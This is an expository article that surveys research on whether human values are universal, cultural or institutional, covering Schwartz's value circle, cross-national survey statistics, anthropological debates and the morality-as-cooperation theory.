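# Are Human Values Universal, Cultural or Institutional? The Evidence and the Layered Models of Where Values Come From

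## What does it mean to call a value universal, cultural or institutional?

Human values are the broad aims and standards by which people decide what to pursue and how to treat one another. Examples include honesty, security, piety, freedom and loyalty to family. People in different societies agree on many values, at least in general terms, but disagree about which matter most and what each one demands. Scholars trace this pattern to several sources: the psychology that all humans inherit, childhood development, the beliefs that one generation passes to the next, the markets, churches and governments under which people live, and individual experience and reflection. Some scholars propose layered models, which attribute values to more than one source and describe how the sources fit together.

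The dispute over these explanations is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. A psychologist who calls a value universal may mean that everyone holds it, while a human rights lawyer may mean that everyone ought to respect it. Surveys can provide direct evidence about the psychologist's claim but very little about the lawyer's.

### Values, norms, judgments and institutions

Suppose a public official must hire one of two applicants for a post. One is her cousin, who could do the job. The other is a stranger who is better qualified.

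The official probably feels drawn to two values, loyalty to kin and impartial treatment of applicants. A value is a broad, lasting aim or standard that a person treats as important across many situations. In an influential 1951 definition, the American anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn described a value as a conception of "the desirable". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, that word separates values from mere desires, because people regard what they value as justified. The official may want to go home early without thinking that the wish deserves anyone's respect. Kluckhohn also allowed a value to belong to either an individual or a group, which is convenient but makes it easy to mistake what a society officially honours for what its members care about.

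A norm is more specific than a value. It is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and may enforce. Oyserman (2015) points out in *Values, Psychology of* that two societies can both value achievement and still differ greatly in their norms about what to achieve, how and when. Similarly, people in two countries may both value family loyalty, but in one they expect an official to find jobs for her relatives, and in the other they expect her to help relatives only with her own money. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich define a norm as a rule about which actions are required, permissible or forbidden, whether or not any legal body recognises it. Heyes (2023), who examines their account at length in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, objects that nobody has explained what an unwritten rule in the head consists of. She prefers to start from behaviour: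 people comply, they punish those who do not, and they comment on both. Defining norms by expectation and enforcement does not commit us to any account of the mental processes behind them.

A norm also differs from a common habit, although people readily confuse the two. Heyes describes an experiment in which researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to a certain kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that this was not allowed. If most officials in a country hire their relatives, some citizens may conclude from that alone that the practice is proper.

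A moral judgment is a verdict that a particular act or person is right, wrong, good or bad, such as "she was wrong to hire her cousin". People who share every relevant value can still reach opposite verdicts because they rank the values differently or disagree about the facts, such as whether a better-qualified stranger would have done the job better.

Culture is information, including values and norms, that people acquire from others and pass on. An institution is a system of roles, rules and sanctions, such as a market, a church, a kinship system or a state. A civil service with an entrance examination and a penalty for nepotism is an institution, and so is a network of relatives who pool their income and shun anyone who refuses to share. The two concepts overlap because people learn an institution's rules from others, but one useful way to separate them is to see what happens when the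 sanctions stop. If the government drops the penalty for nepotism and officials promptly start hiring cousins, the institution was sustaining their impartiality. If they go on choosing the better applicant for decades, or after moving to a country where nobody would punish them for favoring relatives, their impartiality no longer depends on the institution.

### Five components of a value

The official's attachment to her cousin may have an embodied component, the part of a value that rests on bodily needs, emotions and evolved dispositions. Heyes cites evidence that 5-year-olds help family members more readily than friends or strangers. This fits an evolved preference, but the children may also have learned it from five years of living in a family. An account of the value therefore also needs a developmental component, the part that forms as a child matures and learns, in any society. Children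 everywhere depend on a few caregivers long before they deal with strangers, and this experience could produce a special concern for familiar people without any inherited rule about relatives.

The cultural component is the part that a person acquires from the beliefs and norms of her group. A public official might absorb it from proverbs about family loyalty, sermons on honest dealing, or her parents' remarks about an uncle who forgot his family once he got rich. The institutional component is the part that particular rules, roles and incentives produce or sustain. Those might come from an examination board and the prospect of dismissal, or from relatives who paid for her schooling and expect a return. The personal component is specific to her. She may have once lost a post to a minister's nephew, or decided on reflection that public jobs are not hers to give away.

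These components can all contribute to a single value, and several can sway a decision in either direction. Someone who knows only whom the official hired therefore cannot tell which components influenced her.

### Four senses of "universal"

Someone who calls loyalty to kin a universal value may mean that everyone holds it. A single person who doesn't care about their relatives would refute that claim if it were taken strictly, so its defenders usually say "nearly everyone" instead.

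To say that every society has a value is a different claim. It means that members teach the value, praise it and appeal to it in arguments, even if some of them privately reject it. Anthropologists mostly use "universal" in this sense. In *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, the American anthropologist Brown (2004) counts as human universals the features of culture, society, language, behaviour and mind that occur among all known peoples "so far as the record has been examined". That qualification matters because existing studies of many peoples omit the details needed to check, as Brown (2017) acknowledges in *Human Universals (1991)*. He also borrowed a set of grades from linguistics: absolute universals have no known exceptions, near universals have a few, and conditional universals appear wherever some further condition holds. For universals outside human biology, the German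 anthropologist Christoph Antweiler requires much less, only that a trait occur among unrelated peoples more often than chance would predict.

Even an absolute universal of this kind doesn't show what individuals care about. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, observed that some of a society's ideals motivate its members, while others persist in official statements but have no effect on private life. Every country may have speeches about impartial public service, for example, even if that ideal doesn't affect how its people live.

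The claim may instead be that any ordinary person could come to hold the value under suitable conditions. Similarly, people in many societies never read, yet their children learn to read when someone teaches them. A person raised where no civil service exists might likewise come to care about impartial hiring. This claim is hard to refute, because finding a society where nobody holds the value does not show that nobody there could.

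Finally, a value may be universal in the sense of being valid for everyone, so that all people have reason to hold it whether or not they do. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of Gandhi, who called non-violence a universal value without meaning that everyone already practised it. The number of people who hold a value can neither establish nor refute its validity, since a whole population can be mistaken. Moral relativism, the thesis that moral standards are valid only relative to a society or some other framework, denies that values are universal in this sense, but it is compatible with any amount of actual agreement.

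All four claims depend on how broadly one describes the value. Heyes notes that most societies have norms against killing and assault and in favour of sharing and helping, but that tolerance of harm varies widely, especially harm to women and outsiders. "Do not hurt people" therefore looks close to universal, but "do not hit your wife" does not. Two anthropologists of law, Max Gluckman and Paul Bohannan, argued over this issue in the 1950s and 1960s. Gluckman worked among the Barotse of present-day Zambia and Bohannan among the Tiv of Nigeria, and both found that local ideas of debt were central to justice. Bohannan thought the Tiv system so distinctive that he left some of its terms untranslated. In *Human rights*, Englund (2016) recounts that Gluckman complained this hid real similarities, and compared Barotse debt with debt in Roman and early English law. Broad descriptions also have a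 drawback. They make agreement easy to find, but knowing that everyone values family is not enough to predict whom the official will hire.

In 2005 the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed three grades of psychological universal. A psychological process that is missing from some cultures is not universal. If people everywhere have it but use it for different purposes, it is an existential universal. If they use it for the same purpose but some turn to it more readily than others, it is a functional universal. If they use it for the same purpose and equally readily, it is an accessibility universal. In the hiring case, loyalty to kin would be an existential universal if people everywhere felt it but relied on it for a livelihood in one place and only for company in another. It would be a functional universal if people everywhere used it to secure help, but thought of it at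 once when filling a post in some countries and only in emergencies in others.

Readiness matters because, according to the evidence Oyserman reviews, even sincerely held values influence what people do only when something brings them to mind. For example, people who value loyalty and tradition trust their government more when the topic is defence spending, but not when it is health care. Two populations could therefore endorse loyalty to kin equally on a questionnaire but differ considerably in how much they favour relatives when hiring.

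Norenzayan and Heine meant their grades for psychological processes, which are not quite the same as values, but researchers have applied them to values too. *A Cross-Cultural Study of Filial Piety and Palliative Care Knowledge* applies them to filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, among Singaporeans and Australians. A comparison of two countries can show that a value falls short of the highest grade, but showing that it reaches that grade would take samples from many societies with little contact between them.

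### Universal and innate

A value present in every society need not be innate. Brown's list of universals, for example, includes cooking with fire, which he classes as strictly cultural. People everywhere can arrive at the same practice because they face the same problem and the solution is within reach. They can also copy it from neighbours or pass it down from a common ancestral population.

Heyes uses the point about common problems against psychologists and philosophers who treat the presence of norms in all societies as evidence that humans inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms. All societies have to secure cooperation, and their members share general abilities to learn and reason, so they may have found roughly the same solutions independently. Heyes grants that this would be implausible if every society had exactly the same norms, for example if all of them forbade marriage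 between cousins and divided goods by one rule of fairness, but norms differ between societies. She also concedes that nobody has worked out how much variation, or what kind, would favour one explanation over the other. Her argument therefore weakens the inference to innateness without showing that norms lack an innate basis.

Better evidence would follow the form of Noam Chomsky's argument about language, which Heyes accepts as a sound form of argument. If children show a trait before their surroundings have given them enough information to learn it, they probably inherited a propensity to develop it. This is hard to show for most values, because adults constantly reveal their attitudes, often without meaning to. In one study Heyes cites, Western parents discussing a picture book with their children mentioned fairness more often when explaining why members of the child's own group deserved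 help than when the characters were outsiders.

Nor does variation between groups show that a value is learned. People with the same inherited capacity to tan differ in skin colour according to how much sun they get. Fear works in a similar way. It protects people where threats are real but makes them miss opportunities where they are not, so natural selection could favour a disposition that responds to local danger. Suppose that humans inherited a tendency to rely more on relatives when strangers and public authorities offer little protection. Officials in a weak state would then favour their cousins more than officials in a strong one, even if nobody had taught the two groups different values.

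Following people who move can help distinguish a response to present conditions, which should fade when the conditions change, from a value learned from one's group, which may last. But a value that lasts is not necessarily cultural, because an inherited disposition might also be set by the conditions of early childhood and kept for life. The test also does not separate inheritance from institutions. In the example of the weak state, the institution supplies the condition and the inherited tendency supplies the response, so the officials' favouritism comes from both.

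### The dispute in anthropology

American anthropologists of the early twentieth century mostly stressed difference. Ruth Benedict's *Patterns of Culture* (1934) portrayed the Zuni of New Mexico, the Dobu islanders of Melanesia and the Kwakiutl of the Pacific coast as peoples who had each built a way of life around a different selection of possible human aims. In 1947 Melville Herskovits, a member of the executive board of the American Anthropological Association, applied this outlook to the planned universal declaration of human rights. He wrote a critical reply to UNESCO, which had surveyed opinion on the subject for the United Nations. According to the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020), he argued that the proposed rights expressed Euro-American ideas of the individual and of private property and would serve imperial aims. Herskovits wrote in a personal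 capacity, and Englund notes that the association's members had never voted on the text. But the association's journal published it, and readers came to treat it as something like official policy.

Scholars dispute whether Herskovits was a relativist. Englund thinks the label is too easy, and points out that Herskovits wrote about a long history of colonial contact and complained that people overlooked "the hard core of similarities between cultures". Herskovits's central question was how the Universal Declaration of Human Rights could avoid stating only the values of Western Europe and America. This question casts doubt on whether every society holds the declaration's values, but it doesn't settle whether those values are valid for everyone. In 1999 the association's members adopted a declaration that took the Universal Declaration as its baseline. The 2020 statement describes rights as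 inherent in human existence and also reports that societies define persons, duties and collective rights differently. These two positions are consistent, because rights could be valid for everyone even if some societies don't recognise them.

Kluckhohn tried to replace the argument with measurement. From 1949 to 1955, his Harvard project compared Navaho, Zuni, Spanish-American, Mormon and Texan communities in one part of western New Mexico. All five lived in similar ecological conditions, so the physical environment could not easily explain their differences. The project produced rich descriptions, but most later anthropologists regard it as a failure because the researchers never found a way to compare the five sets of values. The French anthropologist Louis Dumont blamed the lack of any account of how values within a culture relate and rank. One publication from the project did offer a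 scheme for comparison. In it, Florence Kluckhohn and Fred Strodtbeck proposed in 1961 that all societies face the same few questions: whether human nature is good, evil or mixed; whether people should submit to nature, live in harmony with it or master it; whether past, present or future matters most; whether to value being, becoming or doing; and whether people relate to one another by rank, as equals in a group or as separate individuals. On this view, the possible answers are few and known everywhere, but societies differ in which they prefer. The official's choice depends largely on the question about how people relate to one another.

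By the 1980s other anthropologists were re-examining some famous reports of exotic exceptions. Ekkehart Malotki showed that the Hopi did have a sense of time, contrary to Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim, and Derek Freeman disputed Margaret Mead's claim that Samoan adolescents grew up without stress. Brown, then a relativist, came to the subject partly by losing a bet against a colleague who claimed that some sex differences in sexual behaviour are universal. His *Human Universals* (1991) used the evidence to describe an imaginary "Universal People", and the psychologist Steven Pinker later reprinted Brown's list of universals for a wide readership. The opening entries in Brown (2002), *Human Universals*, include aesthetics, attachment, baby talk and beliefs about death, few of which are values, and Brown has since said that he would reconsider one item, the Oedipus complex. The list also doesn't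 rank its items, so it can include both affection and etiquette without indicating which a given people would sacrifice for the other. Psychologists such as Shalom Schwartz used questionnaires to study how people rank values.

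## Do people in different countries hold the same values?

To compare how people in different countries rank values, a researcher needs a list of values that makes sense in all of them. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, derived ten broad values from three requirements of human life: individuals have bodily needs, people must coordinate with one another, and groups must keep functioning to survive. He argued that people express these requirements as goals, which they can discuss with each other. Conformity, for instance, answers the need to curb impulses that would hurt others or disrupt the group. The table lists the ten values with some of the items that represent them in his questionnaire, and with the average rank that Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, found for each in samples from 13 countries.

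| Value | Central goal | Sample items | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, creativity | 2 (tied) |
| Universalism | Tolerance and concern for all people and for nature | Equality, social justice | 2 (tied) |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Helpful, honest | 1 |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Obedient, politeness | 5 |
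| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Humble, devout | 9 |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and one's society | Social order, national security | 4 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority | 10 |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Ambitious, capable | 6 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Pleasure, enjoying life | 7 |
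| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life | 8 |

Schwartz also predicted how the ten values would relate to one another. Someone bent on personal success often has less time for people who need help, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. A person who keeps to inherited customs has less room for novelty, so tradition conflicts with stimulation. Benevolence and conformity are compatible, because both lead people to behave in ways their close group approves of. Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The rows of the table follow the order of the circle, with the last row next to the first, except that tradition and conformity share one slice. The values also fall into four broader groups. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity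 and tradition), and self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) is opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

These general tendencies don't match every dilemma. Benevolence and universalism are neighbours on the circle because both involve concern for others, and people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. But the two conflict when the official must choose between her cousin and a better-qualified stranger for a post.

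### Testing the circle

Schwartz tested the theory with a list of 56 values, each followed by a short explanation. Respondents rated every value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 for something opposed to their values to 7 for something of supreme importance. They first picked their most and least important values, which gave them reference points for rating the rest. Schwartz preferred ratings to rankings partly because people may care equally about two values, and partly because ratings let them reject a value.

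A later instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, consists of short descriptions of people and what matters to them. Respondents say how much each person is like themselves. The European Social Survey uses a version with 21 items, three for universalism and two for each of the other values. Some people give high ratings to everything and others give low ones, so GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, recommends centering the scores. This means subtracting each respondent's average rating from their score on every value. Someone who rates security 6 and most other things 5 then looks the same as someone who rates security 4 and most other things 3. Centering makes priorities comparable, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly people hold values in general.

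To test for the circle, Schwartz calculated the correlation between people's ratings of every pair of values in each sample. He then used a statistical procedure to place all 56 values on a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together. "Pleasure" and "enjoying life" should lie near each other, for example, and far from "devout". Finally, he checked whether the map divided into ten regions in the predicted order. Because the test uses correlations between ratings rather than average ratings, two countries could both reproduce the circle even if most people in one put tradition first and most people in the other put it last.

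Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz and his collaborators gathered 97 samples, mostly of schoolteachers and university students, with 25,863 respondents in 44 countries. The opposition between openness and conservation appeared in 96 of the samples, and the one between self-transcendence and self-enhancement in 94. All ten values had separate regions in only 29% of samples, but in 84% each value either had its own region or shared one with a predicted neighbour. Ten samples reproduced the predicted order exactly, and all but one of the 97 came closer to it than a random order would. Western samples matched the prediction somewhat better than those from the Far East and South America.

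Local researchers could add values they thought were missing from the list, and nearly all of these fell where the theory would put them. Chastity, for example, fell in the region for tradition. Schwartz also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, but it formed a region in only 42% of samples, even under a lenient criterion, and he concluded that it was not reliable across cultures. This shows that the theory could fail such a test, which makes the success of the other ten values more impressive.

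Still, researchers have some discretion in where they draw boundaries on a map, and stricter statistical methods have recovered less detail. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reviews several analyses of the European Social Survey in which researchers could distinguish only seven values and had to merge some neighbours. Researchers also disagree about how well the circle fits poorer countries. An earlier analysis of the same survey had concluded that it fits "somewhat less well" in less developed societies. Strack and Dobewall objected to the word "somewhat". They re-examined 98 samples from 33 countries after separating out acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of content, and proposed an impartial measure of how far each country departs from the circle.

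More recent work divides the same circle into 19 narrower values, for example by separating independence of thought from independence of action. Researchers have tested a questionnaire for these values in 49 cultural groups from every inhabited continent, and found the predicted order around the circle across the groups. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the questionnaire measured all 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60. The two broad oppositions have strong support, while the boundaries between neighbouring values depend more on the questionnaire and the population. Schwartz limited his test to contemporary literate cultures, so it doesn't show whether foragers or herders who have never been to school organise their values in the same way.

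### A common ranking

Schwartz and Bardi found that people in different countries mostly agree on which values matter most, which would not follow just from values being organised alike everywhere. They first analysed representative or nearly representative samples from the 13 countries used for the ranks in the table, including Chile, China, Finland, Israel, Japan and Russia. They then repeated the analysis with teachers from 56 countries and students from 54. On average, benevolence came first in all three sets, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power came last.

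An average ranking might not resemble the ranking in any particular country. Schwartz and Bardi therefore correlated each country's ratings of the ten values with the average ratings in the other countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that a country's ratings rise and fall across the ten values exactly in step with the average. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 general samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

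The clearest exceptions came from Africa, where the mean correlation was 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. All the black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. So did students in Fiji and the Philippines. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, respondents did not clearly distinguish several values, so unreliable answers probably explain part of the poor fit. They can't explain all of it, because the African samples agreed closely with one another, at 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students. This agreement suggests that people in several countries share a different ordering of values.

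Two groups' value ratings can correlate at 0.90 even when the groups disagree considerably. Any two groups that put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom will correlate fairly well, even if they rank the values in between differently. For example, teachers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Teachers cared more about security, tradition and conformity, and students more about pleasure and excitement. The ranking also depends partly on the items used to measure each value. When Schwartz and Bardi repeatedly split the items for each value into two random halves, the importance scores from the two halves correlated at 0.82 on average, after correction for length. The order is fairly stable when the items change, but small differences in rank are not very reliable.

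Another possibility is that people everywhere have simply learned to say that they care about honesty more than wealth. Schwartz and Bardi reply that ratings are related to behaviour in many countries, including voting, consumer purchases and choice of occupation. This shows that differences between people's ratings are meaningful, but it does less to support the common ranking. If everyone exaggerated their concern for benevolence by the same amount, benevolence would rise in the ranking but its correlations with behaviour would not change. Schwartz and Bardi also cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people with a stronger tendency to present themselves favourably do not give values higher ratings. This evidence also concerns differences between individuals, so it could not reveal an exaggeration that everyone shared.

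Schwartz and Bardi explain the ranking by what societies need to function. Families and other close groups cannot last without cooperation, so adults everywhere teach children early and often to be helpful, honest and loyal. Concern for outsiders matters mainly where people must deal with them, such as in schools and workplaces, which would explain why universalism ranks a little below benevolence. Groups also need members who work and solve problems, and they must let people satisfy some of their own desires. The explanation is plausible, but Schwartz and Bardi devised it after seeing the ranking, and they acknowledge that they have no definitive evidence for it.

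Values may instead have spread from one country to another. Schwartz and Bardi reasoned that diffusion should make neighbouring countries especially alike, but they found that countries outside Africa were hardly more similar to their own region than to the world as a whole. This is evidence against diffusion between neighbours, but it doesn't rule out worldwide diffusion through schooling or world religions, which would make countries similar regardless of region. Teachers and students would be most exposed to this worldwide diffusion.

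The ranking appears early in life. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* describes a picture-based survey of 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand. The children already showed the broad structure and the common ranking typical of adults. But by age seven they had been listening to parents and teachers for years, and none of the six countries is in Africa or Asia, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

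### How much do countries differ?

National averages don't show how values vary among individuals. If Swedes on average value tradition less than Nigerians do, almost every Swede might value it less than almost every Nigerian, or the two populations might mostly overlap. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, addressed this question with three data sets, each based on a different questionnaire. The first covered 41,968 teachers and students in 67 countries. The other two used representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries.

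Their main tool was the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in a measure that lies between groups rather than within them:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The share of the variance in people's answers that lies between countries is 0 if every country has the same average, and 1 if the averages differ and everyone within a country gives the same answer.

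Suppose the intraclass correlation for some value is 0.10, meaning that 10% of the variance in ratings lies between countries and 90% within them. If the total variance is 1, the standard deviations are the square roots of 0.10 and 0.90, or about 0.32 between countries and 0.95 within them. Two countries whose averages are one between-country standard deviation apart differ by 0.32 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.33, within-country standard deviations. If the ratings in each country follow a bell curve, the two distributions overlap by about 87%, and a random person from the higher country would outscore a random person from the lower one only about 59 times in 100. Even for two countries near opposite ends of the world's range, four between-country standard deviations apart, the distributions would overlap by about half.

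Fischer and Schwartz found that people in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about value priorities. They concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere agreed that values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence were important. Religious devotion varied much more, and differences between countries accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the item "devout".

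Fischer and Schwartz also asked which values could represent a culture, in the sense of a system of shared meanings. Such a value should differ between countries, and people within each country should broadly agree about it. Only conformity showed this pattern. A value like benevolence fails because people nearly everywhere endorse it, so it does little to distinguish societies. The finding fits the earlier evidence from Africa, where the samples stood out mainly for the unusual importance of conformity.

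The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in a value that lies between countries, which is different from the share that comes from culture. Countries differ in wealth, institutions and the age of their populations as well as in culture, and all of these can contribute to the variance between them. Some of the variance within a country is also cultural, because Catholics and Protestants or city-dwellers and villagers may learn different values. The rest reflects individual experience and temperament, including some genetic influence. An intraclass correlation of 0.10 therefore means that we can predict little about a person's values from their country, and it doesn't mean that culture accounts for a tenth of the variance.

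The results also depend heavily on the subject. In the seventh and latest wave of the World Values Survey, which covered 87,882 people in 59 countries, the average intraclass correlation (the share of variance that lies between countries) was about 0.09 for questions about science and technology, 0.13 for the economy, 0.26 for religion and 0.31 for sexuality. The importance of family hardly varied. At 0.31, if two countries' average answers were one standard deviation of country means apart, their distributions of answers would overlap by about 74%, and anyone who moved from one country to the other would easily notice the differences. Even so, no question had more variance between countries than within them.

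These figures differ from the broad agreement that Fischer and Schwartz found partly because the questions were of a different kind. Schwartz's items name general aims, such as equality or family security. Many questions about sexuality ask for a moral judgment on whether a particular act, such as divorce, is ever justifiable, and people who share the same aims may still judge that act differently.

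### What an average can reveal

In 2014 Schwartz replied to those who took low intraclass correlations as evidence that national cultures hardly exist. He argued that a culture is a system of emphases and expectations outside any individual, rather than a set of values that most members hold. People encounter it in their schools, laws, workplaces and everyday dealings, and in his view it shapes both institutions and individuals. People respond to its pressure differently, depending on their temperament and experience, so nobody's values need match it. But averaging over many people cancels most of the individual differences and leaves the effect of the culture they share.

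People's values can be compared to trees on a windy coast, which grow in many shapes. A single tree may lean towards the sea because of the slope beneath it. But if a thousand trees lean inland on average, the prevailing wind is a likely cause, even if the average lean is slight and no tree leans by exactly that amount.

In the example with an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the real variance between countries is 0.10. Sampling 1,000 people from each country adds a chance variance of only 0.90 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0009, to the country averages. About 99% of the variance in the observed averages (0.10 ÷ 0.1009) is therefore real, but even a precise country average is a poor guide to any one person's values.

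A precise national average is still hard to interpret. A repeatable difference between two countries could come from beliefs that people pass on, present incentives, poverty or an ageing population. Schwartz's account includes the effects of schools and laws, so it combines the cultural and institutional components of a value, which this inquiry needs to separate. Averages cannot separate them, because people in the same country usually share both a culture and its institutions.

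An average can also misrepresent a divided society. If half of a country's citizens are devout and half are firmly secular, the mean describes a moderate piety that few of them have. In the World Values Survey, countries whose citizens disagree more among themselves, such as India and South Africa, have averages closer to those of the rest of the world. This may be because the answers of opposing groups cancel out. A researcher comparing countries therefore needs the spread of answers as well as the mean.

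### Do the answers mean the same thing?

All these comparisons assume that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group, a condition called measurement invariance. Statisticians usually test it in three stages. Configural invariance requires that the same items belong together in every country. Metric invariance also requires that a given difference in the underlying value produces the same difference in answers in every country. Scalar invariance also requires that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, whichever country they live in.

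The last condition matters because translation can affect how people rate a value. Suppose the word for "obedient" sounds like praise in one country's language and suggests servility in another's. People in the first country would then rate "obedient" higher on average, even if people in both countries cared equally about conformity.

The seven values that researchers could distinguish in the 21-item European questionnaire reached metric invariance but not scalar invariance. This means researchers can compare how strongly religiosity goes with tradition in Portugal and Norway, but comparing the average importance of tradition in the two countries may not be meaningful. The 19-value questionnaire did better in a test across eight countries. Ten of its values reached exact scalar invariance, and all 19 passed an approximate test, which allows small differences in measurement between countries.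 How small those differences must be is partly a matter of judgment, and eight countries is far fewer than the 60 or so in the larger comparisons.

A failure of scalar invariance does not show the direction of the error. A translation that makes a value sound more appealing can create a difference between countries or hide one, so it might raise or lower the intraclass correlation. The common ranking is less vulnerable to this bias. The bias would have to be very large to move power above benevolence, and to produce the ranking itself, it would have to work in the same direction across dozens of languages, since Schwartz and Bardi's questionnaires existed in 39 language versions. Claims that one country values security slightly more than another are much less reliable.

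People may also use the scale differently or judge themselves against different standards. In a strict society, a fairly obedient person may think of herself as a rebel because her neighbours are more obedient. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect, and it could make countries look more alike than they are. Fischer and Schwartz considered both this effect and differences in response style and ruled them out as explanations of their results. This matters because an artefact that shrank the differences between countries would have produced the consensus they report.

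People in different countries may endorse the same value but have different conduct in mind. The maps from Schwartz's original samples give some reassurance, because 44 of the 56 items fell in the predicted region in at least three-quarters of the samples, which means that people associated them with much the same other values. Others, including "healthy", "self-respect" and "detachment", seemed to vary in meaning. But even when a value's position on the map is stable, it does not show what people would do to honour that value. People in every country could associate freedom with creativity and independence, even if those in one country thought mainly of free speech and those in another of freedom from debt.

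Psychologists call the concrete examples that people attach to a value its instantiations. Researchers compared the instantiations of several values in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom and found some meaningful differences between the countries, but the examples varied more within each country than between countries. This resembles the result for the values themselves, and it suggests that people in different countries who agree on a value also mean similar things by it. The comparison covered only three countries, so it can't show how far the pattern extends.

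Norms differ between societies in ways that abstract values don't show. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a survey published in 2025, covered 25,422 people in 90 societies and 150 norms for behaviour in everyday situations. Some societies were more permissive in general, while others were more permissive only about certain behaviours or in certain settings.

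### Are values converging?

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked new samples of people many of the same questions in successive waves. In answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, national averages moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions between 1981 and 2022. Many social scientists had expected trade, mass media and economic growth to bring countries closer together. The divergence was modest overall but steep on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The standard deviation of country averages rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on the importance of teaching children obedience.

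Australia and Pakistan, for example, moved in opposite directions on obedience. The share of Australians who named it as an important quality for children to learn fell from 39% in the country's first survey to 18% in the most recent, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. On other questions, the gap opened because Western countries changed while others did not.

The findings are compatible with the large overlaps that Fischer and Schwartz reported. Doubling the standard deviation of country averages quadruples the variance between countries. If the variance within countries stayed the same, an intraclass correlation of 0.10 would rise to about 0.31, so most of the variation would still lie within countries. The questions with the sharpest divergence are also mostly about particular acts or raising children, which are closer to moral judgments and norms than to Schwartz's broad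 aims. People in different countries could increasingly disagree about divorce, for example, while still caring about family.

Among the 33 countries with data from each of the last three full decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, so the trend is not simply a result of new countries joining the survey. Values in these countries were not significantly further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s, which suggests that the divergence has slowed.

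Wealth explains some of the differences in values between countries. Rich countries tend to resemble one another, and those in the West have moved furthest from the rest of the world. But growing richer has not had the same effect everywhere. Income per head in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Over a similar period, the share of people who named responsibility as an important quality for children rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell slightly in Canada. Neighbouring countries have also become more alike, and countries with similar religions hold similar values even after accounting for wealth and location. These correlations are evidence against the idea that prosperity alone leads every society to the same values,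 though they do not establish what caused the changes.

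## Do all societies praise the same kinds of conduct?

Questionnaires such as Schwartz's provide little evidence about foragers and herders who have never been to school. For many of these peoples, the best evidence is what anthropologists wrote while living among them. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched such records from 60 societies for seven kinds of conduct and found almost nothing but approval. The records support the claim that people in most of these societies praise most of the seven kinds, but they don't show which kind people put first when two conflict. Curry's conclusion in Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code," goes further than this evidence supports.

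### Seven problems of cooperation

According to Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, morality is a collection of solutions to problems that arise wherever people live together. The theory draws on game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others choose. In non-zero-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss, everyone can gain by cooperating, but various obstacles can stop them, and each calls for a different solution.

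Helping relatives has a genetic explanation. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

where relatedness is the probability that the relative shares the gene through common descent. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so a gene for helping them spreads only if the benefit is more than eight times the cost.

Groups need to coordinate. For example, hunters who can catch large game only by working together must agree on where and when to meet, and shared conventions and loyalty help them do so. People who exchange favours risk meeting someone who takes without giving back. They can protect themselves by helping only those who return help, and trust, gratitude and revenge help them do this.

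The other four kinds of conduct settle conflicts over food, territory or mates without a destructive fight. Rivals can display their strength, and the weaker one can give way, which makes both bravery and deference useful. They can also divide the resource, or leave it with whoever had it first.

The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard all seven as morally good, except that they may condemn cooperative conduct that defeats a larger cooperative purpose, such as bank robbers' loyalty to each other.

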